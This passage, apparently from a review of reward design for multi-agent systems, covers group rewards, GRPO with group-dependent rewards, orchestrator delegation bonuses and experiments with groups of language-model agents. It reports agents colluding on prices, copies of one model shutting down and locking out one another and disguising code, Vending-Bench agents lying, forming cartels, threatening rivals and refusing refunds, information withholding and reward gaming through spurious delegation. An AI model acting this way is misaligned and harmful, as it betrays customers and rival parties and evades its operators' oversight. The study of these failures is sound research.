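The method lacks the guarantee that a difference reward provides. The network learns totals that rank whole runs correctly, but each agent maximises only its own part of the total, so it could raise that part while lowering the total. The learned penalty for taking isolated apples suggests that this did not happen on a large scale in Harvest.

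The researchers present their method as a proof of concept. They tested it in one game with five similar agents and judged every run with an exact formula, which is more consistent than human judges would be. Their baselines were agents rewarded for their own apples, so the results do not show whether the method would beat a shared reward, a difference reward or inequity aversion.

### Automated repair of reward terms

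Designers can also keep event bonuses but check the incentives they create before long training runs. Urgun and Gungor automated this with a language model, GPT-6.1 Sol, that edits the reward, which is written as a short program. For each task, they design a separate tool in advance to measure where the incentives go wrong.

In the kitchen game, the tool replays each recorded situation twice, once with a cook acting and once with it standing still, and compares the rewards. The game's built-in bonuses gave 5 points for picking up any cooked soup, even one that nobody had ordered. In 150 test runs, agents trained on these bonuses delivered 407 soups, all of them worthless. Most contained one onion instead of three.

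Penalising the worthless soups stopped the agents from making them, but the agents then delivered nothing. They began to deliver valid soups after the language model also gave both cooks credit for useful ingredients in the pot and added a small penalty for picking up a dish too early. The model then revised the reward again to give the supplier credit when a cook collected a valid soup, and the score on the development run rose from 111 to 129.

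The table shows the average scores from new training runs that tested the final rewards in two kitchen layouts and a foraging game where two agents have to collect each piece of food together.

| Reward design | Kitchen divided by a counter | Two separate kitchens | Foraging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | 0 | 0 | 0.704 |
| Hand-made bonuses | 65.6 | 194.8 | 0.664 |
| Language model with training results only | 65.1 | 345.3 | 0.742 |
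| Language model with analysis tools | 37.3 | 372.1 | 0.747 |
| Language model with analysis tools and incentive measurements | 87.2 | 380.4 | 0.882 |

The foraging result shows how a sensible bonus can discourage teamwork. The hand-designed reward gave each agent a bonus for approaching its nearest food, even when this took the pair further from any food they could reach together. The corrected reward slightly penalised such moves and gave a larger bonus for approaching a common target.

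Urgun and Gungor also tested a different division of the bonuses in the repaired reward, which gave 4.5 points for a useful ingredient to the cook who put it in the pot and 1.5 to the supplier. When the cook received all 6 points, the supplier nearly stopped passing ingredients, and the average score fell from about 68 to 0.4. The division matters only if the learning algorithm keeps each agent's reward separate, because adding the rewards together gives the same total either way.

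The evidence for the repair method itself is less certain. The researchers ran each search once and trained with each final reward five times, always using two agents. In the divided kitchen, the repaired reward beat the hand-made one by 21.6 points, but the 95% interval (−8.8 to 50.3) includes zero. With twice as much training, its lead over the reward from the language model that saw only training results shrank to about 5 points.

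### When each agent learns its own shaping

The repair is to design the rewards for the whole group together. *On the Fundamental Limitations of Decentralized Learnable Reward Shaping* (Akella, 2025) tested what happens when each agent instead learns its own extra reward from what it can see. Three simulated agents had to spread out over three landmarks without colliding.

Agents with learned shaping scored −24.2 on average, and ordinary independent learners scored −23.2. This difference could easily be due to chance. Agents trained with a central critic scored 1.9. The independent and centrally trained agents had the same rewards, so the gap between them comes from how they learned, not from conflicting incentives.

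This fits the idea that a shaping term based on local information cannot account for effects on agents out of view. But Akella used only one environment, one shaping design and three random seeds, too little to establish the "fundamental" limits in the title.

The centrally trained agents had the highest score, but they did worst if the designer's real goal was to cover landmarks. They covered only 0.27 of the three landmarks on average, while the agents with learned shaping covered 0.89 and the independent learners 0.96. Akella suggests that the central agents took up positions that reduced the total distance to the landmarks, which the reward measured.

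### Selecting whole groups of hens

Animal breeders face a similar choice between individual and group performance. A hen in a crowded cage may lay more eggs than its neighbours because it takes their food or injures them. Suppose that in a cage of five, an aggressive hen lays 20 more eggs a year than a gentle one but causes each of the other four to lay 30 fewer. A breeder who selects the best individual layers will choose the aggressive hen, although the cage as a whole lays 100 fewer eggs a year with it than with a gentle hen in its place.

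In *Group Selection for Adaptation to Multiple-Hen Cages* (1996), the geneticist William Muir housed related hens together and selected or rejected each family based on how its whole cage performed. Within a few generations, far fewer hens died, and egg production rose.

Selection by cage resembles a shared reward because the whole group is selected or rejected on one result. The lazy agent problem is smaller here because the hens in a cage are related, so an inherited tendency to harm neighbours is likely to appear in several of them and lower the family's result. A designer can create similar conditions by giving every agent a copy of one policy and keeping the policies whose groups perform best. The designer then has less need to know which agent caused the result, but must run a whole group to test each policy.

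### The group objective still has to be right

All of these designs depend on choosing the right measure of group success, W. If W is wrong, a reward better aligned with it can make the agents pursue the wrong result more effectively. On the simulated highway, for example, a car given a difference reward based on average speed would receive a higher reward for stopping on the ramp whenever this raised the average.

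Even a correct formula can leave out something people care about. In the bar experiment, the best result put 132 of the 168 guests on one overcrowded night, because W measured only the value of each night and not how evenly the guests shared it.

Su and colleagues argue that designers should describe their goals in ordinary language and let language models write the reward code. They cite Eureka, in which GPT-4 wrote rewards that outperformed human experts' rewards on 83% of 29 simulated robot tasks. They acknowledge that there are still few direct demonstrations with several agents, and that an instruction such as "agents should cooperate" could mean sharing resources, keeping out of one another's way or actively helping. Each reading gives a different W. Caftory and colleagues point out that learned rewards face the same difficulty, because a fixed measure may be inadequate where people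 disagree about the goal or change their minds.

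## Language-model agents trained and deployed in groups

A developer can influence a group of language-model agents during training and at deployment. In training, rewards are used to adjust the network that each agent runs on. At deployment, the network normally stays fixed, and the developer gives the agent a goal through a written instruction such as "maximise your profit". The agent receives no reward for following the instruction, and how it interprets the instruction depends on its training. When a deployed group behaves badly, the cause may therefore be the instructions, the training or both.

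### Scoring each answer against the others

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) is a common way to train language models. The model writes several answers to the same question, and each answer's score is its reward minus the group's average reward. Training makes answers with positive scores more likely. If the reward for an answer depends only on that answer, subtracting the average reduces noise and leaves the goal unchanged.

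Some newer rewards depend on the whole group of answers. For example, developers may pay a bonus for answers that differ from one another, because reinforcement learning tends to make a model repeat itself. Gao, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament*, proved that subtracting the average then changes what the model learns to do. With two answers that earn r₁ and r₂, the first answer's score is

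r₁ − (r₁ + r₂)/2 = (r₁ − r₂)/2

Anything that raises both rewards equally has no effect on the scores. If both answers have a quality of 0.8 and the reward is tripled when they differ, two different answers earn 2.4 each and two identical ones earn 0.8 each. Every score is zero in both cases, so the model gets no signal to vary its answers.

In a group of K answers, training on these scores has the same average effect as paying each answer

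Uᵢ = rᵢ − (1/(K−1)) · Σ rⱼ

where the sum runs over the other answers. Each answer earns its own reward minus the average of the others' rewards. These payoffs add up to zero, so the answers compete in a tournament, and one can gain by lowering the rest. An ordinary individual reward ignores externalities, while this one counts them with the wrong sign.

The correction, Team-GRPO, scores each answer with a difference reward, which is K times the amount the answer changes the group's average reward. With only two answers, removing one leaves nothing to compare, so the method instead adds both rewards and subtracts an estimate that does not depend on the answer being scored.

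Suppose that 60% of people answer yes to a survey question and 40% answer no, and that a developer wants the model to answer in the same proportions. The reward for an answer rises with its share among people and falls with its share among the other answers in the group. Gao and colleagues give a formula for where training settles, which produces these results:

| Training method | Share of "yes" answers |
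|---|---|
| GRPO, two answers per question | 100% |
| GRPO, four answers | 80% |
| GRPO, eight answers | 73% |
| Each answer's own reward, with no group average subtracted | 70% |
| Team-GRPO, any number of answers | 60% |

The 70% is the Nash equilibrium when each answer is chosen to maximise its own reward. Larger groups bring GRPO closer to this equilibrium, but never to the 60% the developer wants.

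The researchers tested this on a 9-billion-parameter model, using real survey questions from many countries. Before training, the model's squared error against people's answers was 0.20. With two answers per question, GRPO raised the error to 0.49 because the model almost always gave the majority's answer, while Team-GRPO lowered it to 0.08. With eight answers per question, the error was 0.18 for GRPO and 0.08 for Team-GRPO.

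In a second test, the model answered each open-ended question ten times. The average number of distinct answers fell from 4.33 to 2.65 after GRPO with pairs, but rose to 4.56 after Team-GRPO. Asked for a random prime number between 1 and 50, the GRPO model answered 23 in seven of ten tries. But the average quality of its first answer rose from 7.58 to 9.04, so a developer who checked answers one at a time would have seen only an improvement. Doubling the weight on diversity made the GRPO model's answers even more alike.

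The answers in these experiments are separate samples from one model, and none can see or interfere with another. Interacting agents given the same kind of relative score would have a reason to hinder one another. A developer can avoid this by comparing a team's result with the results of independent runs. Gao and colleagues note that methods of this kind do not have the problem.

### Rewards for delegating work

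Many language-model systems have an orchestrator, an agent that divides a job into parts and starts other agents, called subagents, to work on them at the same time. The Chinese company Moonshot trained its Kimi K2.5 model to do this. According to the *Kimi K2.5 Technical Report* (2026), the orchestrator's reward has three terms:

r = λ₁·r_parallel + λ₂·r_finish + r_perf

The last term scores the finished job. Training on that term alone tends to produce an orchestrator that does everything itself, so r_parallel adds a bonus for starting subagents. The orchestrator can collect this bonus by starting many subagents without dividing the job usefully, which the researchers call spurious parallelism. To discourage this, r_finish rewards the share of subtasks that the subagents complete.

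The completion reward does not rule out trivial subtasks, which a subagent can easily complete. Moonshot therefore reduces both weights, λ₁ and λ₂, to zero during training, so that only the quality of the result is rewarded at the end. Until then, the bonuses still change which behaviour earns the most reward. An orchestrator that learned to delegate too much in that period would discover that working alone was better only if it tried it again.

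Moonshot also limits the time a job may take, which it measures in critical steps. For each stage, it counts the orchestrator's steps plus those of the slowest subagent. If a job takes 60 steps of work and the orchestrator needs one step to divide it, three equal parts take 1 + 20 = 21 critical steps, while parts of 58, 1 and 1 take 59. Useless subagents don't lower the count, and they don't raise it as long as they finish before the slowest one, but they still use computing power.

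In training, the orchestrator's accuracy and its use of parallel work rose together. According to Kimi's announcement of the model, delegation cut the time for a job by a factor of up to 4.5. However, the amount of parallel work is a poor proxy for the time saved. *SwarmBench* (2026) compared several models as orchestrators. Kimi K2.5 ran the most subagents at once, but Gemini 3 Flash, which ran a moderate number, saved the most time.

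Moonshot's design trains only the orchestrator and keeps the subagents fixed. The researchers chose this because whether the final result is right or wrong does not show how well each subagent did its part. If the subagents also learned from the result, some might learn to do nothing. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) lists this "lazy agent" problem among the known failures of language-model teams that share a reward.

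Penalizing each agent for the amount of text it writes, a common way to save computing power, can make idleness worse. Suppose that a team gets the right answer 70% of the time when its fifth member does nothing and 71% of the time when it works. If a right answer is worth 1 point to everyone, the fifth member gains only 0.01 points on average by working, so a penalty above 0.01 points makes doing nothing the better choice. The idleness then comes from the incentives as well as from a failure to learn. Freezing the subagents prevents them from learning to be idle, but also from learning to work better as a team.

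### Competing agents in shared markets and code

*Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (Anthropic, 2026) describes experiments that placed groups of the company's Claude models in shared environments without further training. In one experiment, three to eight agents bought goods at the same wholesale price and resold them, each with the goal of maximising its own profit. When the agents could talk privately, they started to collude almost at once, and by the third round they had agreed on minimum prices.

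Collusion can follow directly from an instruction to maximize profit. Suppose that two sellers each buy a product for 10 per unit, and 100 customers buy one unit each from whichever seller is cheaper. If both charge 20, they split the customers and each makes a profit of 500. A seller that cuts its price to 19 makes 900 in that round, but if the other responds by undercutting it, both soon earn almost nothing. A seller that expects this does better by keeping its price at 20. Customers then pay more, but neither seller's goal includes their interests.

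The agents still matched one another's prices to the penny when they could communicate only through a public list of offers, and Anthropic counts this as collusion too. Matching is weaker evidence than an explicit agreement, because fully competitive sellers would also end up at a single price, close to 10. The evidence of collusion is therefore how far the common price stays above cost.

In another experiment, three copies of the same model received incompatible instructions, each to rewrite the same program in a different programming language. At first, none had information about the others. Each soon treated the others as deliberately obstructing it. They shut down one another's processes, locked one another out and disguised their own code. Testing the three instructions separately would not have revealed the problem.

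How the conflict ended depended on the model. The researchers ran 120 trials with each model. With Claude Mythos 5, 98% of trials ended in a truce, though in some of these one agent had first locked the others out. With the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most conflicts ended by force or not at all. The instructions were the same for every model, so they cannot explain this difference.

The agents also overused a shared resource. They had to submit jobs to a system with limited capacity, and without a way to coordinate, they flooded it with requests. In one run they sent 2.4 million requests and the system accepted 117 jobs. Each agent improved its own chances by sending more requests, just as each agent in the commons gained by using more.

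### Cartels in Vending-Bench Arena

In Vending-Bench Arena, language-model agents run competing simulated vending businesses. *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (Anderson, 2026) reports that Claude models in this test lied, formed illegal cartels, threatened rivals and refused to pay refunds. Anthropic attributed the behaviour to two parts of the models' training, one specific to business tasks and one that taught the models to resist agents that tried to exploit them. The behaviour disappeared when Anthropic left both parts out of the training of Claude Opus 4.8.

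This is some of the most direct evidence that training can determine how deployed agents treat one another. It also fits the pattern of a reward term that is sensible for an individual agent but harms the group, since a developer has good reasons to want an agent that others cannot cheat. But Anthropic removed both parts together, so the result does not show which one caused the cartels, or whether the fault lay in the rewards or the training examples.

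Anderson predicts, but does not show experimentally, that other kinds of group training will fail in other ways. If developers reward agents according to how much each seems to have contributed, the agents may exaggerate their own part or hide their work so that others cannot take credit for it. Training agents to cooperate fully could make them too willing to join in when others misbehave.

### Hundreds of agents in social dilemmas

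In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested whether a group's outcome depends on what users ask their agents to do. They asked three small models, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini, to write strategies for three games. Half the prompts asked for a selfish strategy and half for one that served the group. The model that wrote each strategy then turned it into a short program, so the researchers could run groups of up to 256 agents without calling the model at every move.

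In the public goods game, each player can keep 1 point or contribute it. Contributions double, and the whole group shares them equally. In the collective risk game, everyone gains if at least half of the players contribute. In the third game, players harvest a resource that regrows more slowly when they take too much.

Groups with a larger share of selfish strategies generally earned less, but results differed between models. In the public goods game, Gemini's selfish strategies still cooperated enough for a good result, while groups made up mostly of GPT's selfish strategies earned close to the minimum. Asking for a strategy that served the group did not guarantee a good result. In the resource game, groups of 64 made up entirely of Gemini's cooperative strategies reached only 50% on a scale from the worst possible result to the best.

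The researchers then simulated 512 users, each likely to copy the model and instruction of another user whose agent earned more. The table shows the final results, averaged over 100 runs.

| | Public goods | Collective risk | Shared resource |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group result, groups of 4 | 65% | 57% | 91% |
| Group result, groups of 64 | 4% | 23% | 15% |
| Users choosing cooperative instructions, groups of 4 | 40% | 18% | 56% |
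| Users choosing cooperative instructions, groups of 64 | 11% | 9% | 19% |

Nobody retrained a model in this simulation, but copying the highest earners had much the same effect as rewarding each agent for its own earnings. Copying could also favour cooperation when groups were small. If half of the users choose cooperative instructions, about one in 16 groups of four consists entirely of cooperative agents, and such groups can earn enough for others to copy them. A group of 64 would almost never be entirely cooperative by chance.

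Group size may not be the whole explanation, because players in larger groups also had a stronger incentive not to contribute. A player who contributes 1 point in the public goods game gets back 0.5 points in a group of 4, but only 0.03 in a group of 64. The agents also could not communicate, identify one another or build a reputation. Willis and colleagues present the results as a sign of possible risks, not as a forecast.

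### Why an agent might give up its own score

The cooperation among OpenAI's agents in the July 2026 security incident at Hugging Face, an AI company, was unplanned. OpenAI believes it generalised from training in which agents worked together. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) reports that the agents made sacrifices for the group. Such sacrifices seem puzzling if training teaches each agent to raise its own reward.

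A shared reward would explain why an agent gives up on its own problem to help others. Suppose five agents each work on a problem, and each receives the total number of correct answers as its reward. One agent has a 40% chance of solving its own problem. If it gives up and helps, it raises each of the other four agents' chances from 20% to 35%. The expected total changes by −0.4 + 4 × 0.15 = +0.2, so training on the total would encourage it to help. Training each agent only on its own answer would discourage helping, because the agent would lose 0.4 in expected reward and gain nothing.

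Training as a subagent could also lead to the same behaviour. A subagent works on whatever the orchestrator assigns, and often has no answer of its own to submit. It may learn to follow other agents' requests without working out whether they help the group. If a later test scores it individually, it might follow a request that lowers its own score. Anderson reports that OpenAI considers subagent training an important reason why its agents deferred to others, and adds that this is the only kind of multi-agent training that public information confirms.

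A third possibility is that neither kind of training is necessary. Agents that help one another can all improve their own results, so individual rewards may be enough to teach cooperation if the agents can reach one another during training. This explains help that benefits the helper, but it does not easily explain an agent that gives up its own score and gets nothing in return. Such an agent would have to be applying a habit from training where it no longer helped the agent.

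Under all three explanations, an agent that accepts a lower score in a test is doing what earlier training reinforced. The test score does not normally change the network, so it does not train the agent to seek a higher one.

Subagent training has the most direct support, because OpenAI is known to use it and Axios describes agents that assigned jobs to others. A shared reward better explains a sacrifice that no other agent asked for. The two overlap if a developer trains subagents on the orchestrator's final result, because the subagents then share a reward and also practice following orders. Moonshot's frozen subagents do not learn from the result, but companies rarely publish how they divide rewards within a team.

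Researchers could test these explanations against each other by training copies of one model under each scheme, then giving every copy the chance to make two sacrifices. One would help the group, but nobody requests it. The other is requested but would help nobody. Agents trained on a shared reward should be more likely to make the first sacrifice, and agents trained as subordinates should be more likely to make the second.

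### Groups that fail although no agent gains from it

Conflicting incentives cannot explain every failure. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative*, Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) built a game in which agents lose nothing by helping each other. Ten copies of a model each hold different pieces of information and need four particular pieces to complete a task. They can ask each other for pieces. Sending one carries no penalty, and the sender keeps a copy. The instructions tell all of them to cooperate and maximise the group's total revenue.

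The researchers compared eight models, all released in 2025, with a simple program that requests, sends and submits everything as soon as it can. Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 79% as many tasks as the program, and Claude Sonnet 4 completed 65%. OpenAI's o3 completed 17%, while the weaker o3-mini completed 50%.

To find out why, the researchers automated one half of the exchange at a time:

| Model | Normal game | Program makes all requests | Program answers all requests |
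|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79% | 99% | 89% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65% | 91% | 80% |
| o3-mini | 50% | 17% | 92% |
| o3 | 17% | 15% | 95% |

When a program answered every request, o3 did almost as well as possible, so it understood the rest of the game. When the agents had to answer requests themselves, they often withheld information. The researchers found explicit plans to withhold information or bargain with it in 39% of o3's written reasoning and in none of Gemini 2.5 Pro's or Claude Sonnet 4's.

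The result for o3-mini is harder to interpret. It answered 95% of requests in the normal game but did much worse when a program made the requests. An agent that simply refused to share should have done badly both times. o3-mini may have had trouble with the larger number of requests from the program, or treated them differently.

The researchers then offered agents $1,000 for each piece they sent, a tenth of the value of a task. This nearly tripled o3's output, to about half of the maximum, but slightly reduced Claude Sonnet 4's. The agents were not trained on the bonus, so it affected their behavior only through what they knew about the game. Here a small individual payment helped the group because it rewarded an action that benefited others. Clear step-by-step instructions also helped, doubling GPT-5-mini's output.

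Of the five kinds of failure, withholding in this game is closest to failed learning, because o3 had a goal that favoured sharing and did not act on it. Groups can also get stuck because each member follows the majority. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, repeatedly told one agent in a group of 50 what all the others thought about an issue and asked which of two positions it supported. The prompt contained no reward and no reason to agree. Across nine models and 100 pairs of positions, the probability of choosing the first position closely followed

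P(m) = ½ (tanh[β(m + h)] + 1)

Here m is the share of agents that support the first position minus the share that support the second. The number β measures how strongly the agents follow the majority, and h measures their own leaning towards the first position. The function tanh rises smoothly from −1 to 1.

With β = 2 and h = 0.1, an agent in an evenly divided group picks the first position 60% of the time, so the group drifts towards it. But if 90% of the group supports the second position, m is −0.8 and the agent picks the first only 6% of the time. The group then stays with the second position, although every member leans towards the first. With a weaker pull towards the majority or a stronger leaning, the group would return to the first position.

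For Google's Gemma 3 27B, more than 60% of the pairs fell in the range where a group can get stuck like this, compared with 60% for Gemini and 30% for ChatGPT. In one case, adding 35 agents that never changed their position was enough to change the position of a group of 50, and the group kept its new position after the 35 left. De Marzo and colleagues call such a state misaligned because it goes against the group's own leaning, but that does not by itself make it harmful or wrong. They created the opposing majorities themselves, so the results do not show how often such majorities form in practice.

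One Anthropic experiment shows how a wrong majority can form without outside help. Groups of four agents had to choose between two options, such as two candidates for a job. The facts available to all four favoured the worse option, while facts available to only one agent favoured the better one. The agents all had the goal of finding the right answer, but groups of most models found it in only 17% to 36% of 400 trials, compared with about 85% for groups of Mythos 5. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time.
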